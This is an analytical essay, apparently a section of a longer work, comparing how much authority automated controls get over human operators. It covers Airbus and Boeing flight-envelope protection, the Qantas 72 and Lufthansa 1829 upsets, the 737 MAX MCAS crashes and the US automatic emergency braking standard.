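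Boeing gave its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, and near the stall the control column becomes heavier to pull. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can override both. John Cashman, Boeing's chief test pilot for the 777, held that the pilot should have ultimate authority. The reasoning is that engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot about to hit the ground would rather damage the aircraft than stay within its limits.

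An airliner's structure leaves some room to exceed 2.5 G, because it must withstand 2.5 G without permanent damage and 3.75 G without breaking. According to the previous section's formula for pulling out of a dive, an airliner diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 350 metres of height at 2.5 G and about 215 metres at 3.5 G. With a hard limit at 2.5 G, the airliner therefore loses about 135 metres more than it would at 3.5 G.

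The extra force is available only at high speed. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, so below about 1.6 times the stalling speed (the square root of 2.5), the wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 G. Exceeding the stall angle then only reduces lift. Boeing's argument is therefore much stronger for the load factor limit than for the angle of attack limit, provided the sensors are right.

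Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 G, twice the A320's limit, which damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. However, the fall began when the aircraft rolled over while the crew dealt with a failing engine, so a hard limit on bank would probably have prevented it.

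### What the accident figures can show

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The third brought electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth brought fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. The report gives these ten-year average rates of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight:

| Generation | Examples | Fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights |
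|---|---|---|
| 2 | Boeing 727, early 737s, A300 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Later 737s, 757, 767, A310 | 0.06 |
| 4 | A320, A330, A350, Boeing 777, 787 | 0.00 |

Generation 2's figure comes from an earlier decade because Airbus shows a generation's rate only for years in which its jets make more than a million flights. Generation 4's rate is zero because its jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents from 2016 to 2025. They made about 21 million flights in 2025, and at generation 3's rate, that many flights would produce slightly more than one such accident.

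The ten-year period excludes Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501, an A320 that stalled and crashed in December 2014, killing 162 people. Both aircraft were in alternate law when they stalled. Over a longer period, according to Airbus, the rate of these accidents is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3.

The protection can't account for all of the 91% reduction in loss-of-control accidents. Generation 4 aircraft are newer on average, and Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for the long decline in accidents. Fatal accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway are also 60% less common in generation 4. Airbus attributes that to fly-by-wire and better management of the aircraft's energy, but limits on bank and angle of attack do little to keep an aircraft on a runway. If general improvements alone had also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60%, reaching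 91% would still require a further cut of about 78%. This rough check suggests that the protection has a large effect of its own.

The figures are much weaker evidence about hard limits, because generation 4 also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, and the published rates do not separate them from the Airbus types. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, so the zero rate mainly reflects aircraft with hard limits.

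Airbus counts an accident as loss of control only if a system failure was not the main cause, so a dive caused by the protection itself would probably appear in another category. The rate for all fatal accidents, which avoids this problem, is 0.04 per million flights for generation 4 and 0.14 for generation 3, so whatever harm the new systems do has not cancelled the overall improvement. These rates exclude the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because its cause was still under investigation.

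### The Hudson ditching

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways 1549, an A320 that had just left New York. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), credits the captain's early decision to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. Without the unit's power, the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law.

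The aircraft was slow enough in the last 150 feet to activate the angle-of-attack protection. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on another pilots' forum, quotes the NTSB report, which found that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risk of a stall. The report also found that the computers had weakened his nose-up commands in the last 50 feet. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 degrees for its weight and flap setting.

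The computers stopped the nose from rising as far as it safely could have. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* says that the protection inhibited the flare, the raising of the nose that softens a landing. The impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin. A pilot with full control might have used the remaining 3.5 degrees to touch down more gently, or might have stalled above the river while trying.

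Airbus's training did not cover this effect. The NTSB recommended that airlines teach pilots how the protection can change the aircraft's response to the stick, but did not recommend removing the protection. The hard limit let the captain pull the stick fully back without stalling, as its supporters promise, but he got less than the aircraft's full performance.

### Qantas 72: two dives from false data

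The protection caused harm on 7 October 2008, on a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the accident in *In-flight upset* (2011). At 37,000 feet in clear weather, one of the three units that supply the computers with air data and the aircraft's attitude began sending short spikes of false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over by hand, but the nose dropped two minutes later.

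The computers already had a defence against false values. They normally used the average of angle-of-attack readings 1 and 2, and checked both against reading 3. If reading 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out single spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through when that period ended. The computers then responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

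The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it lost 150 feet, the ATSB reports. It then responded normally. The dive took it down 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft dived again and lost 400 feet, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

The first dive threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Three seconds after the second dive began, the controls dropped to alternate law, and no more dives followed. The captain flew by hand, using instruments that did not depend on the faulty unit, and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive. The crew never found a way to clear the fault. On the advice of engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the flight control computers,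 but the warnings continued.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit, then redesigned how the computers process its data. The manufacturer improved the unit's self-test. The ATSB could not establish what had triggered the spikes, though it could not rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier, in 2006, without causing a dive.

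This was a new kind of failure. A human pilot might misread an instrument, but would be very unlikely to push the nose down in level cruise because one of three sensors briefly showed an impossible value. Peer reviews, safety assessments and simulations all missed the problem when Airbus developed the system in the early 1990s.

Unlike the published record of Auto GCAS, the ATSB's report includes the flight hours needed to calculate a rate of harm. This was the only such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, which was within the certification limit for a failure of that severity. If the average flight lasted five hours, that is about 5.6 million flights. At generation 3's current rate, about a third of a fatal loss-of-control accident would be expected in that many flights. Preventing 91% of such accidents would save about 60 lives if each crash killed 200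 people, while the dive caused 12 serious injuries and no deaths. This estimate attributes the whole difference between the generations to the protection, and a single event is a weak basis for a rate. Still, the harm would have to be much greater to outweigh the benefit.

### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors outvote the third

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao toward Munich when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. Their readings agreed, so the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. This kind of voting relies on sensors failing one at a time, but ice can affect several at once.

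The frozen readings were harmless at first. The protection starts at a smaller angle as an aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, and near 31,000 feet that angle fell below the frozen value. The computers then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, descending at up to 4,000 feet per minute.

The pilots levelled off by pulling back on the stick, but had to keep pulling to hold their height. After exchanging messages with engineers on the ground, they switched off units supplying air data to the computers. That put the controls into alternate law, which removed the protection and let the pilots use the stick normally again. They flew on to Munich, and nobody was hurt.

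In an emergency directive that December, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned that in the worst case even holding the stick fully back might not stop the descent, and told crews in that situation to switch off two of the three air data units. Regulators later required airlines to replace the types of sensor most likely to freeze.

In this case the pilots were right to oppose the system, and they had several minutes to find out that it was wrong. They could keep pulling against it or disable it, but they could not override it in proportion to how sure they were. With a soft limit, a stronger pull might have been enough, although pilots could then also override the protection when it was needed.

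### The JetBlue upset and the recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to preliminary findings on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes NTSB records. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* describes how the autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The crew therefore did not have to regain control, and they diverted to Tampa.

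The suspected cause was one of the elevator aileron computers, which turn commands into movements of the control surfaces. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that these computers were vulnerable to solar flares when running a recent software version, L104. EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The fault had injured people when the aircraft dropped 100 feet. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates the original order, explains that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure.

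The order covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Newer aircraft only needed their previous software restored, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed different hardware. In the United States, the FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 aircraft might need the change, at three hours of labour each.

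The cause remains uncertain. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that aircraft normally survive this because several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one with the error. Daniels, an engineer who worked on the A380's landing gear software, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess.

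The solar explanation puzzled space scientists because radiation that day was unremarkable, according to Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*. This makes a solar flare less likely, but a cosmic ray could still have flipped a bit, since cosmic rays reach cruising aircraft every day. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, suggests that the dive happened as control switched from one computer to another. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline already knew of a recurring fault during such switches, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be true, because a flipped bit could have triggered the switch.

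Nobody has shown that the envelope protection itself commanded this dive, as it did on the Lufthansa flight. The incident is still relevant because L104 was meant to guard against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Going back to the old software therefore removed a known hazard but also gave up whatever safety the update had added. Neither the EASA directive nor the FAA's includes an estimate of that added safety.

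### Reaction time or precision?

Slow reactions are a weaker reason for Airbus's limits than for automatic braking. The crew of Air France 447 had more than three minutes to push the nose down but did not recognise the stall. Sullenberger reacted quickly and had the stick fully back before touchdown. The protection helped him because it is hard to fly within a few degrees of the stall without crossing into it, especially while handling an emergency.

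The computers' precision is more valuable when a pilot has less time to act. With a minute to spare, a skilled pilot can approach the stall gradually and ease off at the first sign of trouble, but a pilot with five seconds to clear a ridge has no time to do this.

Airbus gives the computer final authority over flight limits, while Boeing leaves it with the pilot on the 777, because the manufacturers disagreed about whether it was worse for a pilot to exceed a limit that should have been enforced or for a computer to enforce one that the pilot needed to exceed. Time and stakes can't explain the difference, since both aircraft carry hundreds of passengers and can stall or approach a mountain equally fast.

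A hard limit also means that if the computers are wrong, the pilot has to notice and disable them before the aircraft reaches the ground. The Lufthansa crew, descending at 4,000 feet per minute, were still more than six minutes from the ground after losing 4,000 feet. At that rate, a crew starting from 3,000 feet would have had 45 seconds to find the right switches. The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft faced a similar problem soon after takeoff.

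## The Boeing 737 MAX: authority given on a wrong assumption about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. On both flights, the automated Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had added MCAS to meet rules on how an aircraft must handle, not because pilots reacted too slowly, and it relied on pilots to react quickly if the system went wrong.

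### A function for the feel of the controls

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the engines and their housings tend to raise the nose further when the angle of attack is already high. This makes the control column feel too light. A pilot tightening a turn should have to pull harder as the aircraft nears a stall, because the resistance discourages pulling too far. MCAS restored the resistance by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

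After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from NASA and ten aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the system. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the first version was mainly for high-speed turns, in which the aircraft might otherwise have failed to meet the handling rules. Boeing later flew such turns at up to about 2 G with the system off and found nothing unsafe.

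In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near the stall. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the stabilizer's maximum movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The JATR could not rule out that the low-speed version also helped prevent stalls.

MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and a full activation took just over nine seconds. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating from one flight to the next.

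Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches. They could also cut power to the stabilizer's motor and move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling on the column was less effective because it moved only the elevators at the back of the stabilizer. Boeing's soft limits on the 777 let a pilot override the computer by pulling hard enough, but on the MAX the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

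Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure and a false activation in normal flight as "major", so by its own ratings a false intervention was worse than a missed one. By the threshold rule, MCAS should have needed strong evidence before acting, but a single sensor was enough to trigger it.

### Where the four seconds came from

The "major" rating depended on pilots responding correctly. Boeing told the NTSB that a crew would easily recognise unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found that this rating was too low to require a second sensor. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should have a catastrophic result, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the one-sensor design.

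Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. In that time, the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which the company thought a crew could easily handle. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The delay was meant to keep test pilots, who know which fault is coming, from responding unrealistically fast. Manufacturers then used it to predict how airline pilots would respond.

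The JATR found no studies supporting the four-second response time. The three-second part dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House committee. The final version of MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees within 10 seconds. The rules did not require Boeing to report the test to the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

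In later simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the failed sensor behind the movement. The pilots did not get the stall warning or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the same sensor would produce. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered MCAS's maximum movement. But AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators concluded Boeing had never tested either the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated false activations.

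Boeing reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would fully undo each before the next. But any movement the crew leaves uncorrected adds up. If pilots reverse only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations, the same as if they had ignored one activation completely.

A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS had no such protection against the kind of false reading that occurred on the accident flights.

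Boeing missed the danger in its formal analysis partly because it had already studied a more serious failure, the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other, and rated it catastrophic. It did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, or examine a single false reading separately. A single false reading was much more likely than the double failure. It had been less serious on the older 737, but MCAS made it far more dangerous.

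### Three crews with the same fault

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° too high | About 20° too high | About 59° too high |
| MCAS activations | Several | More than 20 | Four |
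| Switches that cut the motor's power | Used until landing | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

The first crew had help from a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit and recognised the problem. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

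On flight 610, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted off. The speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps. They reversed its input, and five seconds later it activated again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, but it resumed when they retracted them. Over the next six minutes they countered more than 20 activations, but they did not fully reverse the last few. By the end they were pulling on the control column with up to 100 pounds of force, according to Fortune (2018).

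The Ethiopian crew had more information, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered changes to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false activation and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew used the switches after the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim, with the stabilizer pushing the nose down. With the power off, they had to correct the trim by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as speed increases and as the aircraft gets further out of trim. The JATR found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force. The power was apparently back on about 32 seconds before impact, because the flight recorder shows two brief electric corrections then. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

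Auto GCAS takes control because a pilot may be unable to act in the last second and a half. On the MAX, pilots were supposed to correct the automatic system's mistakes, and Boeing allowed them four seconds to react in its safety assessment. But a faster reaction would not have been enough on its own. The Lion Air crew countered activations for minutes without finding the cause, while the Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but before correcting the stabilizer's position. Pilots had to work out what was wrong during a stream of warnings, some of them false, and then take the right steps in the right order.

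Investigators disagreed about how much responsibility the pilots bore. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's final report described a chain of nine factors, including pilot errors and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. According to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022), Ethiopia's investigators blamed false sensor data and repeated MCAS activations. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia had left out evidence that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off part of the sensor. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also argued the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time.

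The NTSB may be right about the procedures, but the safety assessment needed an estimate of how often ordinary crews would follow them under those conditions. Three crews are too few to estimate that rate, but two of them lost the aircraft, and the one that landed had an extra pilot.

### The 2020 redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required changes to the aircraft. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. The total movement it can command is limited, so pilots can still control the aircraft by pulling on the column. Pilots had to train for these failures in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

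If the two sensors disagree, the computers switch MCAS off because they cannot determine which is right, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. An Airbus has a third sensor to resolve this, but two are enough for the MAX because it can fly safely without MCAS. The design reduces false interventions but increases missed ones.

Two sensors can still be wrong together, as the frozen ones on Lufthansa 1829 were. The other two changes would then matter most, because they limit the harm even if the computers don't detect the error. The original safety assessment had relied on pilots to limit the harm.

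### Was it only Boeing?

The redesign suggests that Boeing's decisions were at fault, rather than automatic control itself. Boeing had already built a military tanker with a version of MCAS that used two sensors. The JATR found that relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard went against the company's own instructions for safe design. During certification, Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so most crews did not know it existed. The House committee describes strong pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule while competing with Airbus.

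The FAA's oversight was also weak. It had delegated much of the certification to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, while its own office overseeing Boeing had 45. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them when it extended the function to low speeds. The JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

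These failures explain well why MCAS relied on a single sensor, but the assumption about pilots was not Boeing's alone. Indonesian investigators found that it followed industry guidelines but was still wrong, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to have the makers of every other US-certified airliner check their assessments too, and to alert foreign regulators. After the first crash, a draft FAA review of MCAS found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. A more careful company would probably have added a second sensor, but it could still have assumed a four-second reaction time in its safety assessment.

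Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. In August 2024 the FAA issued a final rule on system safety assessments, updating a regulation that the JATR had urged it to revise quickly.

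The act also addressed the warnings that had confused both crews. It barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The MAX does not have one. When the deadline came, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, it required every MAX to have an additional check on angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. Airlines were given three years from the MAX 10's certification to fit both to aircraft already in service.

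## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking is for drivers who may be looking at a phone and do nothing at all, whereas Boeing relied on trained pilots to correct MCAS within seconds. It is also far more common than any of the aircraft systems. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). With this rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made the system compulsory on new cars, vans and pickups. By NHTSA's count, rear-end crashes involving such vehicles killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000 in the United States in 2019, and traffic crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians that year. The agency expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

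### From sensor to brake

A camera, a radar or a combination of the two detects vehicles and people ahead. The computer works out how far away an obstacle is and how fast the gap is closing, and divides one by the other:

time to collision = distance / (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

A car doing 80 km/h that is 50 metres behind one doing 20 km/h closes the gap at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, so it will hit the slower car in three seconds if both keep their speed and the slower car is in its path. Where the road bends to the left, a car parked on the right can be straight ahead for a moment without being in the way. Honda gave the regulator this example of when a system might brake unnecessarily.

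The computer also has to calculate how late it can brake. For a stationary obstacle, the last moment comes when the time to collision falls to v/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 8 m/s², the firm braking assumed in the earlier example, that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. A faster car therefore has to brake earlier, when the obstacle is further away and harder to identify.

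Unlike braking time, the time needed to steer around an obstacle hardly depends on speed. Moving two metres to the side at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. Below roughly 50 km/h, a car can still brake in time when it is already too late to swerve. Above that speed, braking has to start earlier than swerving. At 100 km/h, a system must brake about 0.8 seconds before the driver would have to start swerving if the car is to stop short of the obstacle. Much of the argument between carmakers and the regulator comes from this gap.

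The car warns the driver before it brakes, so that automatic braking may not be needed. The US standard requires a pulsing sound at least 15 decibels above the cabin noise, with the radio turned down, and a red symbol close to the driver's line of sight. NHTSA chose this position because research had found that a symbol low on the instrument panel draws the driver's eyes off the road and slows the response. It also preferred a symbol to words. Some cars display "BRAKE" as an instruction to the driver, but some drivers thought it meant that the car was braking. They complained to Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, that the word had appeared but the car had not stopped.

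If the driver does not respond, the car brakes by itself. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds the missing force. The second case is an unusual kind of override because the driver has already decided to brake, and the car changes only how hard.

### Who can stop the car from braking

A driver might want to switch the system off before setting out, or to cancel the braking once it has begun.

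UN Regulation 152, the standard used in Europe, allows an off switch. According to NHTSA, the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to turn the system off, and it comes back on whenever the driver restarts the car.

The US standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as in force in August 2026, bars manufacturers from providing an off switch or other control that stops the system from meeting the standard's requirements. Police vehicles are an exception, since officers sometimes use their cars to disable a suspect's vehicle or drive in tight formation. The system may also turn off when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when something else on the vehicle interferes with it. A trailer without its own brakes can jack-knife if the car towing it brakes hard, and a snowplough can block the sensors. In such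 cases NHTSA expects the car to disable the system automatically and show a warning light.

Carmakers, suppliers and dealers had asked for a switch to turn automatic braking off, many of them citing the UN regulation. The dealers' association pointed to a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their automatic braking. A suppliers' group noted that drivers of many existing cars can turn the system off in places where a structure predictably triggers it by mistake. Honda and the dealers argued that false braking could become substantially more common without that option. NHTSA was not persuaded. It thought a switch would reduce the number of lives saved, and it regarded false braking as an engineering problem for the manufacturers with weaker systems to solve.

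A car brakes without asking for approval because there is no time to ask. Lack of time doesn't explain the ban on an off switch, since drivers can take as long as they like to decide whether to turn the system off before they set off. The regulator took that choice away because of what was at stake. The ban also removes a pressure on designers. Pilots could switch off Auto GCAS in the F-16, so its designers had to make a system that pilots would want to leave on. American drivers who get a bad braking system will have to complain or buy a different car.

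Manufacturers can partly get around the ban. They may still fit a button that turns off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, and may make the same button turn off emergency braking until the car is next started.

Standard No. 127 sets almost no requirements for cancelling the braking once it has begun. Carmakers had objected that braking at high speed could prevent a driver from steering away when that would be safer. NHTSA doubted that this would happen often, since a swerve needs a free lane beside the car and a driver who can handle the manoeuvre at speed. It added that the rule does not specify what the system must do when the driver steers away.

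The tests also leave open whether swerving must cancel the braking. During them, the driver holds a straight course and releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so a car could apparently pass either way. Manufacturers can therefore choose between what the Airbus section calls a soft limit and a hard one. Transport Canada describes cars whose drivers can override the braking by turning the wheel, so at least some manufacturers have chosen the soft limit.

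### How early should a car brake?

Standard No. 127 requires the system to work at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h when there is a vehicle ahead, and from 10 to 73 km/h when there is a pedestrian. In the track tests, which cover a narrower range, the car must not touch the obstacle at all. eCFR lists these tests:

| Situation | Car's speed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, driver does nothing | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
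| Stationary car, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 km/h | No contact |
| Car ahead doing 20 km/h | 40–100 km/h, with driver braking at the higher speeds | No contact |
| Car ahead brakes, 12 to 40 metres away | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No contact |
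| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | No hard braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | No hard braking |

Several of the pedestrian tests also take place in the dark. That matters because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

These demands go far beyond the industry's earlier agreement. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, but the agreement's highest test speed was 40 km/h, and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds.

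The carmakers' main objection was that a car can avoid contact at high speed only by braking before the computer is sure of the danger. Honda said current systems would have to intervene with much less reliable recognition of what was ahead. Bosch, which supplies braking systems, reported difficulty getting its sensors to agree on an object consistently and in time once the speed reached about 75 km/h. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, was among those proposing a compromise in which cars would have to avoid contact at low speeds but only reduce their speed at higher ones. For pedestrians, it suggested no contact up to 30 km/h and, above that, an impact at no more than 25 km/h, which it said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%. Volkswagen examined 56 rear-end crashes at closing speeds below 50 km/h and found no serious injuries, but acknowledged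 that the sample was too small to be statistically meaningful.

The safety groups answered that the tests are already easy, because they take place on a dry, straight, even surface with no rain or fog. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that a car required to stop completely in those conditions will also do better in worse ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, said that some systems were already avoiding every collision at 70 km/h, the highest speed it had tested. Its pedestrian results were less encouraging. Of the 194 systems from model year 2023 that it rated in daylight, 33 avoided the dummy in every test, and at night 12 of 114 did.

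NHTSA kept the no-contact requirement, relying on a court ruling that lets it demand more than existing technology can deliver. It had tested six cars from model year 2023, and one of them avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every kind of test. That car succeeded in only two of five runs in the hardest test. An earlier consumer-rating programme accepted five successes out of seven, but the new standard allows no failed runs.

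The objection confuses the ban on light contact with the high test speeds, which are what force the computer to decide early. If a car braking at 8 m/s² from 80 km/h were allowed to hit a stationary one at 10 km/h, it could start braking half a metre later, which would give the computer only about 0.02 seconds more to decide. Allowing an impact at 40 km/h would give it a third of a second more, but that would be a real crash. The carmakers had a better argument for allowing light contact when they pointed to the variation between test runs, because the allowance would keep a car that stopped half a metre too late from failing.

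### Two tests for false braking

The last two rows of the table describe the standard's only tests of whether a car brakes when it shouldn't. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks, which some sensors have mistaken for an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking to any the driver applies. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 9 km/h every second. A car that braked for the plate at 0.2 g would pass.

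Several manufacturers and suppliers wanted to drop both tests. One suppliers' group argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any particular test, and that modern sensors no longer make these mistakes. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the tests resembled real driving. Porsche preferred the tests in UN Regulation 152, which include bends and turns. Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety supported the US tests. NHTSA agreed that bends and turns were relevant but said it could not test everything. It kept its two tests as a minimum, writing that they were "by no means comprehensive, nor sufficient" to eliminate the problem.

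Having eight kinds of test for missed interventions and only two for false ones could affect how engineers tune the systems. When NHTSA defended the no-contact rule, it observed that manufacturers design cars to meet whatever thresholds it sets. If so, a manufacturer short of time has more reason to make a car brake early than to make it brake only when it should. But the agency thinks manufacturers already have a strong incentive to avoid false braking, because their customers dislike it, and says this incentive has worked for other technologies.

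The standard also doesn't limit how often a car may brake falsely in ordinary use. LeClair and colleagues proposed such limits per flight hour for small aircraft. If a car brakes falsely once every 100,000 km, somebody who drives 15,000 km a year would experience it about once in seven years, and a few runs on a test track would almost certainly not reveal it. A hundred million such cars, each driven 15,000 km a year, would brake falsely 15 million times a year.

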